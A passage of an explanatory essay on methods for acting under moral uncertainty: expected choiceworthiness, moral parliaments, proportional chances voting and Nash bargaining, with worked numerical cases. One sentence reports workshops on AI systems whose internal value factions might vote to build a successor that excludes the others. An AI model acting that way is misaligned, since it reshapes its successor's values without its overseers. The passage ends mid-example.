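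Giving each view a fixed share avoids the need to compare them. The fourth view gets 0.1 per cent of both regions however many points its supporters claim, and bargaining can limit its influence in a similar way. But fixed shares also ignore real differences in stakes. If, according to the fourth view, a single probe in Far would destroy everything of value, controlling a thousandth of Far is useless, just as cancelling one atomic test in a thousand would not have addressed Teller's worry.

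### Infinite stakes and missing scales

On some views, the stakes are infinite. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99 per cent sure of utilitarianism, on which saving the ten has a value of 10 and the lie a value of −0.01. He gives 1 per cent credence to an absolutist theory on which no number of lives can justify a lie. If lying has a value of minus infinity on that theory, its expected value is also minus infinity, however small his credence in the theory, provided it is above zero.

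Ross suggested either accepting this or saying that Doug should have at most an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject the second reply as overconfident, since Kant and Elizabeth Anscombe were absolutists on some readings. Accepting the result doesn't give Doug an answer either. He should also have some credence in a view on which letting the ten die is absolutely wrong, so telling the truth has an expected value of minus infinity too. If he also has some credence in views on which each act is infinitely good, neither expected value is defined.

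Their main defence is that the same thing happens with doubts about facts, such as whether an infinitely good heaven exists, so moral uncertainty adds no special problem. That is fair, but it leaves Doug without advice. They also point out that the infinity depends on the choice of common ground. Doug assumed that the two theories agree about the value of a life. They could instead agree about the badness of a lie, in which case saving lives is infinitesimally important on absolutism and the lie does 999 times more good than harm on utilitarianism. If Doug is unsure which comparison is right, he should lie as long as his credence in the second version of utilitarianism is at least 1/999 of his credence in absolutism. (MacAskill and colleagues put the fraction at 1/99, which fits a lie that costs 0.1.)

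Doug could also treat absolutism as only a ranking, on which lying is worse than not lying but not by any particular amount. MacAskill and colleagues would then score it by the Borda rule. With only two options, each theory has the same influence per unit of credence, and lying wins by 99 to 1. Absolutists may find this unfair, because the ranking no longer shows how serious they think lying is.

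Other theories do not rank every pair of options. A person choosing between careers may think it better to be an outstanding clarinettist than a mediocre philosopher, but be unable to rank the two careers if she would be excellent at both. MacAskill and colleagues suggest filling in such gaps in every consistent way, and calling one option better only if it has the higher expected value each time. This leaves few choices unsettled if the gaps are small. But on some theories two kinds of value, such as beauty and wellbeing, can never be traded off against each other. The gaps could then be filled with arbitrarily large differences in value in either direction, so even a 0.1 per cent credence in such a theory blocks a recommendation whenever an option gains one kind of value by losing the other.

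### Bounded and unbounded views of the future

In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill examine how hard it would be to reach a future at least half as good as the best one humanity could achieve. They call a moral view easygoing if many futures meet this standard and fussy if few do.

Unbounded views on which value grows in proportion to resources are fussy. On these views, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Placing an upper limit on value may not make a view much less fussy. If the limit applies to the universe as a whole, humanity affects so little of the total that the value it adds still grows almost in proportion to resources. If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and goods and bads have separate limits, devoting one part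 in 10²² of resources to bad things can spoil the future. A view is easygoing if it subtracts the bads from the goods before applying a low limit, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find such views implausible for other reasons.

They then consider someone who divides her credence equally among three views. "Common-sense utopia" is a society like ours without its worst flaws, confined to the Solar System.

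| Future | Unbounded | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

She must choose between two strategies. The safe one gives a 90 per cent chance of common-sense utopia, with 5 per cent each for the best future and extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future.

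The table sets the units by assuming that the views agree about the gap between extinction and the best future. Range normalisation is another way to set them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view bounded only above can share a unit because they treat bad things in the same way, and the two bounded views can share one because they treat good things in the same way. This method multiplies the unbounded view's figures by 10,000 and leaves the other two columns unchanged. The results below follow from the table, with extinction at 0, and their units differ from row to row.

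| Basis of comparison | Safe strategy | Ambitious strategy | Common-sense utopia as a share of the best future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 | 53% |
| Worst to best (range) | 0.14 | 0.17 | 40% |
| In pairs | 167 | 1,667 | 0.03% |

The ambitious strategy is far worse than extinction in the first row and ten times better than the safe one in the last. Common-sense utopia meets the fifty per cent standard in the first row but falls far short of it in the last, so whether the person should be easygoing also depends on which comparison is used. Using variance normalisation and their own assumptions about how likely various futures are, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the safe strategy only slightly better than the ambitious one.

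Moorhouse and MacAskill reject methods that fix the scale by the best or worst feasible future, because those futures depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under such a method, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the unbounded view's weight to less than a billionth of its previous level, even in choices whose effects had not changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the unbounded view should have the most influence among futures better than extinction, but they draw no firm conclusion about which strategy is best.

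Comparing the views in pairs also brings fanaticism back. If the two bounded views keep equal credence, the ambitious strategy wins whenever credence in the unbounded view is above about 8 per cent. Only the view bounded only above counts strongly against that strategy, because it puts enormous weight on the worst future. If the person drops that view, a credence of 0.003 per cent in the unbounded view is enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that one could resist this by supposing that, before knowing anything about the world, supporters of the unbounded view would want most of their influence in universes where people could create far more value than in ours, perhaps an infinite amount. They would then have very little say in our universe.

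## Deciding by a moral parliament

In a moral parliament, imaginary delegates represent each moral theory in proportion to its probability. Each theory therefore has a fixed amount of influence, however high the stakes are on that theory, and its delegates decide where to use it. The delegates bargain over various issues and vote, and the person acts on the result. According to Newberry and Ord, Nick Bostrom suggested the idea in 2006 and developed it with Toby Ord. Bostrom first described it publicly in the blog post *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009).

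Bostrom's example is a person with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, but the utilitarians can give up their influence on those issues to win on the ones they think most important. The person might then live selfishly except for donating part of her income to research on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term potential.

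Bostrom called the moral parliament "a kind of metaphor" and left many of its details unspecified. In a later comment, reproduced in the online discussion *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, he ruled out blackmail between delegates but admitted he had no rule for setting the agenda. Newberry and Ord's 2021 report is more specific about how delegates vote.

### Proportional chances voting

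Newberry and Ord's preferred procedure has four steps.

1. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The foundation director's parliament would have 50 delegates for Expansion, 30 for Home and 20 for Preservation.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes on one motion for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate casts one vote for one option.
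4. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

If the option with the most votes always won, 51 delegates could ignore the other 49. Under proportional chances, each vote in a parliament of 100 adds one percentage point to an option's chance of being chosen, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain. Suppose ten delegates plan to vote for an option that the other 90 consider 1,000 points worse than a certain compromise. Persuading those ten to back the compromise is worth 100 points in expectation to each of the 90, who should be willing to concede a lot to get their votes.

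*Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2020) explains why a fair voting rule needs chance. An electorate might contain three factions, with 55, 25 and 20 per cent of the voters. Each has a favourite option that the others dislike, but the first two like a compromise almost as much as their favourites. A fair rule would let those two give the compromise an 80 per cent chance and leave the third faction's favourite with 20 per cent. Without a lottery, an option either wins or loses, so any rule that lets the first two factions secure the compromise also lets them make the third faction's votes irrelevant.

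A lottery can also select an option that hardly anyone supports. To avoid this, Bostrom, and later Newberry and Ord, have the delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins (plurality voting). This is meant to keep the incentive to compromise without leaving the decision to chance.

### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord test the parliament with the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. They give no values for the dishes, so the numbers below are only an illustration. Each number is the amount by which a dish falls short of the best dish according to a given theory, in units that the theories are assumed to share.

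| Theory | Delegates | Pork pie | Linguine | Curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only human welfare counts | 40 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Vertebrates count too | 30 | −50 | 0 | −1 |
| All animals count | 10 | −50 | −50 | 0 |
| Pork is forbidden | 20 | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Credence-weighted average | | −30 | −5.4 | −1.1 |

As before, My Favourite Theory selects the pie and My Favourite Option the linguine. On these numbers, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) selects the curry.

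Newberry and Ord think the parliament would most plausibly choose the curry too. Delegates for three of the theories would bargain hard to prevent votes for the pie, the all-animals delegates would do the same against the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry.

The bargaining is harder than this suggests, because the human-welfare delegates like the curry least and would be worse off with a deal in which everyone votes for it than with no deal. The other delegates can make up for this only by offering something outside the menu, such as votes on how Kira spends her weekend. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, but the choice of dinner then depends on which other motions come before the parliament. MEC can settle the dinner without considering other motions, but it requires a common scale, which the parliament does not.

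Kira's case also shows a risk of the trick. Suppose there are no deals, and the delegates who forbid pork all vote for the curry. The pie gets 40 votes and the other dishes get 30 each, so the pie wins, although 60 delegates consider it gravely wrong. Those 60 could easily have defeated the pie by uniting behind one dish. But they believe a lottery will decide, and moving votes between the linguine and the curry would not lower the pie's 40 per cent chance.

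The *Polymath-style attack* discussion reproduces a general statement of this problem by a commenter named Harras. One reply is to vote on only two options at a time, or to use approval voting, in which each delegate can support several options. Another is to eliminate the weakest option and vote again, with delegates who forget the earlier rounds. In Kira's case, eliminating either the linguine or the curry would be enough to defeat the pie.

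### The three views in parliament

If the three groups cannot agree on anything, each votes to take both regions. Expansion then has a 50 per cent chance of 100 points, Home 30 per cent and Preservation 20 per cent. The table compares this with three other ways of voting, listing the groups' values in the same order.

| How the delegates vote | Expected values under the lottery | Values if plurality decides |
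|---|---|---|
| Each group votes to take everything | 50 / 30 / 20 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| All support the simple split | 50 / 30 / 20 | 50 / 30 / 20 |
| All support the market division | 75 / 60 / 20 | 75 / 60 / 20 |
| Expansion and Home agree to take Far and Near respectively, and Preservation votes to take everything | 72 / 64 / 20 | 90 / 80 / 0 |

The simple split gives every group exactly what it can expect from voting without a deal. The market division is better for Expansion and Home and no worse for Preservation, so all three could accept it.

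The delegates would still have to keep their agreement to vote for the market division. If Expansion and Home vote for it regardless, Preservation's 20 delegates can vote to take everything and expect 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 points. The other two groups would then expect only 60 and 48. Each group has a similar incentive to break the agreement, so a parliament that can't make agreements binding could end up back at 50, 30 and 20 points.

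Heitzig and Simmons designed a voting method, MaxParC, that makes such promises conditional. Each voter rates every option from 0 to 100, and a rating of 13 means "I approve if fewer than 13 per cent of voters do not." The organisers then draw one ballot at random, and of the options that voter approves of, the one with the most approval overall wins. If everyone rates the market division at 1, everyone approves of it and it is certain to win. If Preservation rates it at 0, the other groups' approval lapses too and the groups return to chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, so Preservation gains nothing by refusing.

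Heitzig and Simmons simulated more than 2.5 million group decisions to measure how much this kind of fairness lowers average satisfaction. On a scale from 0 for a voter's least preferred option to 100 for the favourite, average satisfaction was about 67 under plurality and several other majority methods, 57 under a random ballot, and 61 under MaxParC. MaxParC's conditional promises therefore recovered less than half of the satisfaction lost by moving from those majority methods to a random ballot.

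### A lottery that never takes place

When Jane consults her moral parliament, she deceives nobody with the false lottery, because the delegates exist only in her imagination. She first works out what bargainers facing a lottery would agree to, then picks the option with the most votes. This is coherent, and Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same two steps in one version of their moral marketplace. They anticipate the complaint that the second step is ad hoc and reply that a theory of moral uncertainty is meant to recommend a definite plan of action, which a lottery does not provide.

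It is less clear that the second step preserves the reason for the first. The lottery is fair to a theory with 20 per cent credence because it gives that theory a 20 per cent chance. Once plurality decides, the theory keeps only the concessions its delegates won. The last row of the table is a counterexample to Newberry and Ord's claim that their version still resists the tyranny of the majority. The delegates for Expansion and Home make a deal without Preservation, which would get an expected 20 points under the lottery but gets nothing under plurality.

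Home's delegates have a reason to leave Preservation out, since they expect 64 points from the deal with Expansion and 60 from the market division. A deal among all three would be more attractive if each extra unit of resources were worth less to a group than the last, because every group would then prefer a sure portion to a gamble with the same average.

The trick cannot work among real communities because, as Newberry and Ord acknowledge, real delegates would see through it, at least over time. Expansion's delegates would then know that 50 votes are enough to win as long as Home and Preservation stay divided, and they would have much less reason to concede anything. The three groups would have to actually hold the lottery. But Heitzig and Simmons recommend lotteries mainly for frequent, everyday decisions, where good and bad luck even out, as they would not in a one-time division of the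 universe. They add that their methods could distribute a budget or seats in a parliament instead of chances of winning, which would bring the groups back to dividing Near and Far directly.

### One decision at a time, or all at once

Newberry and Ord claim that the parliament is somewhat sensitive to stakes, since delegates can save their bargaining power for the decisions that matter most to them. They can't do this when there is only one decision with two options. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10 per cent sure that it is seriously wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would probably favour abstaining. In the parliament the two sides have nothing to trade, so eating meat wins with 90 per cent of the votes.

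The *Polymath-style attack* discussion suggests letting delegates bargain before they know which decisions will come up, or adding dummy bills that nobody will carry out. Delegates who cared intensely about meat could then trade away their votes on the dummy bills. But the outcome would depend on what those bills were about, and the decision-maker would have no obvious way to choose them.

Newberry and Ord regard intransitivity as a major theoretical defect of their proposal. Suppose a person divides her credence equally among three theories.

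| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Worst | Second |
| B | Second | Best | Worst |
| C | Worst | Second | Best |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The parliament's verdicts therefore form a circle, which voting theorists call a Condorcet cycle. This happens because plurality rule turns each two-thirds majority into a firm verdict. A real lottery would give the majority's option a two-thirds chance in each choice, without declaring either option better.

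Deciding one motion at a time can also produce a series of choices that is worse on every theory than some other series. Newberry and Ord describe this problem without a numerical example. Suppose a parliament represents three equally credible theories and votes on three proposals. Each proposal is worth 10 on a different theory and −1 on the other two. Every proposal loses by two votes to one, so the total is 0 on each theory. If all three had passed, the total would have been 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 on each.

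The delegates could reach that result if they considered the three proposals together, because each delegation would trade its votes on two proposals for support on the third. Bundling more decisions leaves fewer such losses, and Newberry and Ord say that the problem disappears if the parliament meets once to settle everything a person will ever do. But twenty yes-or-no decisions make more than a million possible packages, so a parliament that had to plan a whole life would offer little or no practical guidance.

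Newberry and Ord settle for the common-sense advice that a person should convene her parliament when the moral stakes are not trivial and the options are fairly well defined, as in the cases philosophers usually discuss. This is reasonable, but it leaves both problems unsolved.

Newberry and Ord reply that intransitivity is almost unavoidable for an approach that avoids fanaticism. They rely on Nick Beckstead's argument that every approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. This reply is only partly convincing, because a timid approach also avoids fanaticism, and they themselves suggest exploring one for moral uncertainty. Their cycle also involves neither a tiny credence nor enormous stakes, so it would arise even among theories that posed no risk of fanaticism.

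### Which rules, and who sits

MEC draws on expected utility theory, which most decision theorists accept, while the moral parliament draws on politics, where no system is agreed to be best. Newberry and Ord concede that fully specifying the parliament may be about as hard as working out the ideal form of government. They treat this as a challenge rather than a decisive objection, and they propose proportional chances voting only tentatively.

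A majority might also change who sits in the parliament. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion describes two workshops on AI systems that combine several value systems by having them vote. Such an AI might consider building a successor that represents only some of its value systems. Those that would be included have a reason to vote for the successor, and the workshops found no voting rule that reliably prevented this. Expansion and Home could use their 80 votes to exclude Preservation in the same way.

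Another participant replies that belief in the lottery helps. Delegates who don't know which proposals to expect would all have a reason to agree in advance never to vote for an exclusion, since any of them might be shut out. But the participant doubts that everyone would agree, because some delegates might hope to exclude their opponents first.

### Other methods as parliaments

Newberry and Ord turn the variety of possible rules to their advantage by describing the rival methods as parliaments too.

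| Method | Equivalent parliament |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The largest party decides everything |
| My Favourite Option | Approval voting, with no deals or tactics |
| MEC | Range voting, with no deals or tactics |

In range voting, each delegate gives every option a score and the highest total wins. Suppose theory *i* has 100*p*ᵢ delegates, where *p*ᵢ is the credence in it, and each gives option *x* the score *v*ᵢ(*x*). The total for *x* is then 100 times the sum of *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ(*x*), so the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness wins. Methods of making theories comparable correspond to rules for how delegates score options. Range normalisation, for instance, requires every delegate to give their theory's worst option 0 and its best 1.

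This account uses the word "parliament" very broadly. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, a survey that introduces key components of the organisation's Moral Parliament Tool, lists My Favourite Theory among the non-democratic methods. Newberry and Ord grant that the idea may seem to add little if every method is some kind of parliament, but they answer that the common framework makes the methods easier to compare and that some parliaments choose compromises that MEC would not.

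Suppose option A is worth 10 on one theory and 1 on another, option B is worth 1 and 10, and option C is worth 6 on both. If we treat the two theories' units as equal, maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) selects C only if the credence in the first theory is between 44 and 56 per cent. At 70 per cent, it selects A.

In the parliament, the first theory then has 70 delegates. Without a deal, they expect 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 1 = 7.3 from the lottery, and the other 30 expect 3.7. If 40 delegates vote for A and 60 vote for C, these figures rise to 7.6 and 4.0. C wins, so the parliament chooses a compromise that MEC does not. But the first theory's delegates agreed to a lottery worth 7.6 and receive an option worth 6, which is less than the 7.3 they expected without a deal.

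Newberry and Ord think a parliament could also choose a compromise that falls below the average of the extremes. Proportional chances voting does not produce this result if the delegates maximise expected value. If C were worth 5 on both theories, every deal involving C would leave at least one side worse off than the lottery between A and B. Delegates would accept such a compromise only if they disliked risk, or if the negotiations followed some other rule. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and model only the negotiations.

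## Bargaining from proportional endowments

Newberry and Ord's delegates bargain before they vote, but the rules don't determine which deal they reach. In 1950 John Nash proposed a formula for determining the deal. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Nash started from four conditions on an agreement between people who bargain in good faith.

- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of anyone's utility scale does not change the agreement.
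- Pareto optimality: no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: parties in identical positions end up with the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one.)

The Nash bargaining solution is the only rule that satisfies all four of Nash's axioms. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is its utility under the agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point, the outcome if talks fail. The rule favours an even division of the benefits, so it selects gains of 4 and 4, whose product is 16, over gains of 2 and 6, whose product is 12.

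Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the formula to moral uncertainty in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. They want a theory with more credence to have more influence, so they raise each theory's gain to the power of its credence *p*ᵢ and choose the option *x* that maximises

(*u*₁(*x*) − *d*₁)^(*p*₁) × … × (*u*ₙ(*x*) − *d*ₙ)^(*p*ₙ),

where *d*ᵢ is the value of the disagreement point to theory *i*. This gives up symmetry and keeps the other three conditions. The options include lotteries.

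### When the compromise wins

In one of their examples, option A is worth 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, option C is worth 0 and 1, and option B is worth 0.7 on both. The disagreement point is worth 0 on both. Let *p* be the credence in the first theory. Starting from B, mixing in a small chance of A raises the first theory's value by 0.3 for every 0.7 that the second loses. Because both values start at 0.7, the weighted product rises only if 0.3*p* is greater than 0.7(1 − *p*), that is, if *p* is above 0.7. By the same reasoning, mixing in C helps only if *p* is below 0.3. If *p* is between 0.3 and 0.7, B has a higher weighted product than any other option or lottery.

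If the two theories' units were equal, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) would select B for the same range of credences, since A would be worth *p*, C would be worth 1 − *p* and B would be worth 0.7. The methods differ outside that range. At a credence of 0.8, MEC selects A, while the bargaining formula gives a lottery with a two-thirds chance of B and a one-third chance of A.

### What happens without a deal

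Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point between a person's theories as something to choose. They consider three options, looking for one that gives sensible results.

- Anti-utopia gives each theory the value of its own worst option. (No single option may be that bad for all of them.)
- The random dictator is the credence-weighted lottery that Armstrong uses to set his scales.
- Doing nothing is the third possibility.

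The result depends on the choice of disagreement point, which was anti-utopia in the example above. With a random dictator instead, B wins outright only for credences between about 0.44 and 0.56. At 0.7, the lottery already gives the first theory an expected value of 0.7, so it gains nothing by settling for B. If the disagreement point is doing nothing, a small view can have a veto. For example, if Preservation valued both regions at 100 points as long as nobody touched them, no agreement could improve on that for its members, and their 20 per cent share would be enough to block every other use of Near and Far.

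Anti-utopia also has a flaw, which appears when we work through another of their cases with numbers. Abdullah runs a grant programme and has credence in two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Proposal | All animals count | Only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
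| Eradicating a disease of humans and animals | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences in the two theories are equal. If he has received only the first three proposals, the theories' worst values are 10 and 0, and eradicating the disease wins with gains of 5 and 9. The fourth proposal lowers the first theory's worst value to −50. Cash transfers now bring gains of 60 and 10, and eradication brings 65 and 9. Cash transfers win because the product of their gains is 600, compared with 585 for eradication. Adding a proposal that Abdullah would never fund therefore changes which one he funds. To avoid this, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt take the worst values only from Pareto optimal options, which excludes the rat experiments.

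Some merits of the approach do not depend on the disagreement point. Dividing a theory into two identical versions changes nothing, because *g*^(*α*) × *g*^(*β*) = *g*^(*α* + *β*) for any gain *g*. Nobody has to compare the theories' units, and multiplying one theory's stakes by a million has no effect. This limits fanaticism, although a fringe theory can still win if the disagreement point is terrible for the leading theory alone.

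The formula also gives Jane a reason to split her money even if both her theories are linear. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, the product is highest when 60 per cent goes to deworming. But it is just as high if she tosses a weighted coin and sends everything to deworming with probability 0.6, because each linear theory assigns both options the same expected value. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin. They think MEC handles such cases better, since under MEC splitting is better only if the theories assign diminishing marginal value to donations.

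In their 2019 draft, they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, which first normalises the theories' values by their spread. In the abstract of the published 2024 article, they call the comparison an open question.

### The moral marketplace

Lloyd also sees no reason why the investment banker's donations should depend on how risk-averse each theory is. Suppose that on her global health theory, which has 60 per cent of her credence, the value of donations to its cause is the square root of the amount, while the theory that favours future generations is linear. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the formula now gives global health only about half of her money. With anti-utopia, it gives 43 per cent. Global health gets less because risk aversion in the bargaining means accepting worse terms to avoid ending up with nothing.

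His alternative first gives each theory's representative a fraction of the decision-maker's resources equal to her credence in the theory. The representative may spend or trade this share. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, sketched a similar "moral marketplace" without the mathematics, and Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant then formalized it. In both accounts, the disagreement point is the outcome if each representative spends its own share as it likes. Jane's two representatives have nothing to offer each other, so her money is split 60/40, however risk-averse either theory is.

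Trade matters more in Procreation, Kaczmarek and colleagues' case in which Jane's even split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism achieved nothing. Let *f*, *c* and *m* be the fractions of her savings that go to fertility treatment, contraception and malaria nets. The values are

10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* for total utilitarianism, and

−10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* for anti-natalism.

Each representative controls half of the money.

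| Utilitarian half / anti-natalist half | Value to utilitarianism | Value to anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility / contraception | 0 | 0 |
| Fertility / nets | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Nets / contraception | −3.5 | 6.5 |
| Nets / nets | 3 | 3 |

Each representative does better by funding its own cause, whatever the other does, but both prefer the last row to the first. Derek Parfit called this an Each-We Dilemma, and a binding contract solves it. The product of the gains is 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is highest when all the money goes to nets.

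Plant notes that if one theory has nearly all the credence, its representative may prefer to fund its own cause and let the other slightly undo the work. This is true if the only deal on offer is to give everything to nets. With 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, the utilitarian side gets a value of 8 without a deal and 3 from nets. But both sides would gain from a smaller deal. If Jane gives 78 per cent to fertility treatment and 22 per cent to nets, the utilitarian value rises from 8 to 8.5 and the anti-natalist value from −8 to −7.1.

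Representatives can trade working time as well as money. In one of Lloyd's examples, Kathleen has some credence in a theory on which she should do climate research and some in a theory on which she should donate to global health charities. The climate representative can use its wages and savings to buy some of the global health representative's working hours. Kathleen then spends more time on research than her credence in the climate theory alone would suggest, and donates everything she can spare to global health.

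Sometimes a representative has no reason either to accept a deal or to refuse it. Suppose a person has 10 per cent credence in Peter Singer's view that we must give away most of our wealth, and the rest in a common-sense morality that permits giving but does not require it. Under MEC, she should give nearly everything, since giving is not wrong under either theory. In the marketplace, the common-sense representative can keep its 90 per cent for a new car or give it away. Kaczmarek and colleagues count both as acceptable, so she must give only the 10 per cent allotted to Singer's view.

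Lloyd does not use Nash's formula to set the terms of trade, because it assumes that every theory handles risk by maximising expected value. He tentatively proposes Position Maximin, a rule that uses only rankings. It takes the Pareto-optimal deals that nobody would refuse, and a deal's score for each party is the fraction of these deals, including itself, that the party does not prefer to it. The deal with the highest minimum score wins. Suppose three parties rank the deals, from best to worst, as X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. Nobody ranks Y last, so its minimum score is two-thirds, against one-third for the others. But if someone lists X in three indistinguishable versions, X's minimum score rises to three-fifths, Y's falls to two-fifths, and X wins. Lloyd assumes that there is a natural way to measure divisible resources, which avoids the problem for money or hours, but a list of separate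 options has no such measure.

### Owning a chance to decide

Some choices involve no resource that can be divided. In Mining Safari, Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine 10 giraffes trapped in shaft A and 20 canaries in shaft B as water rises. The rescuer can fully block only one shaft. She is torn equally between Singer's utilitarianism, which gives all these animals the same status, and Shelly Kagan's view, on which a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe.

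| Choice | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence would kill every animal. Instead, each representative owns a lottery ticket that gives it a chance of deciding equal to the credence in its theory. Without a deal, Singer's representative expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15, and Kagan's expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. Both do better if they agree to block neither shaft, whoever wins the lottery. This agreement is also the Nash bargaining solution.

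On these figures, bargaining leaves both shafts unblocked, while MEC would block shaft B by 12.5 to 12. But this difference results from an error. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that six giraffes and 12 canaries survive if the rescuer blocks neither shaft, which should be worth 18 and 9. With those values, MEC would also leave both shafts unblocked.

### Three owners and two regions

In the three-view example, each group starts with its share of both regions, worth 50, 30 and 20 points. Expansion should give up its part of Near, Home should give up its part of Far, and Preservation can hold some of each. If the two larger groups took only enough to keep their original 50 and 30 points, Preservation would have 51.7. Its gain of 31.7 points is the surplus from trade, measured in Preservation's points.

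The groups can share the surplus at fixed rates. One more point for Expansion takes a ninetieth of Far, which costs Preservation two-thirds of a point. One more point for Home takes an eightieth of Near, which costs Preservation half a point. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the gains of Expansion, Home and Preservation, then

(2/3)*a* + (1/2)*b* + *c* = 31.7.

The unweighted product *abc* is highest when the three terms on the left are equal, so each group gets a third of the surplus. If the groups weight the product by their shares, the terms are in the ratio 50 to 30 to 20.

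| Division | Expansion | Home | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple split | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Unweighted bargaining | 65.8 | 51.1 | 30.6 |
| Unweighted, after Expansion splits in two | 73.8 | 45.8 | 27.9 |
| Bargaining weighted by share | 73.8 | 49.0 | 26.3 |
| Market | 75 | 60 | 20 |

Every form of bargaining here gives preservation a gain, whereas market prices gave it none. The difference is due to the disagreement point. If the groups measured their gains from a baseline of receiving nothing, the weighted formula would reproduce the market division, because both would then maximize the same product.

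The third row shows a serious problem with the unweighted version. If Expansion registers as two identical views with 25 per cent each, it gets two of the four equal parts of the surplus. It gains eight points at the others' expense without persuading anyone. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted product and say that the difference from the weighted one doesn't matter for their purposes, which is fair for Procreation, where the theories have equal credence. Weights are essential when communities can split. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) adopts them for the same reason in games where players are unsure of one another's types. Weighting arguably counts each share twice, once in what a group owns and again in its bargaining power, but a rule that rewards splitting is harder to defend.

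Preservation's gain also creates envy. In the weighted division, Home values Preservation's portion at 34.6 points and its own at 49. But Home's share is one and a half times as large as Preservation's, and Preservation's portion scaled up by that factor would be worth 51.9 points to Home, more than Home's own portion.

Expansion and Home might also ask why they need Preservation's agreement. Nash's formula assumes that nobody trades unless everyone signs, but the two larger groups could swap regions privately for 72 and 64 points. Both would prefer that to the unweighted division. If Home also gave Expansion a little of Near, both would do very slightly better than under the weighted division. Preservation therefore gets its gain only if it can block a trade between its neighbours. No pair of groups can improve on the market division by trading privately. The problem doesn't arise with only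 two theories, as in Kaczmarek and colleagues' worked cases, because there is no third theory to leave out of a deal.

### Acting on a lottery

The lottery is harder to accept in Trolley, where a person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley. One representative wants the highest possible chance of a push and the other wants the lowest, so they can't make a deal to remove the man's one in ten chance of dying.

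*Rational Bargaining* (2026) raises the general objection that a rational decision-maker would randomise between outcomes only if she were indifferent between them, whereas the Nash solution can select a coin toss over either of its outcomes. A possible defence is that when many donors each toss a coin, the population ends up splitting its money. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt answer that one should work out what a single uncertain person ought to do before thinking about how to coordinate a population.

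Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a version of the marketplace that follows the parliament's two steps. Instead of tossing a coin, the decision-maker chooses the option that the lottery would most probably have selected, so the man is safe. If two options tie, either is acceptable. As in the parliament, a minority view that makes no deal has no influence.

### How much to bargain over at once

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection is the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She is torn equally between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

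| Choice | Utilitarianism | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

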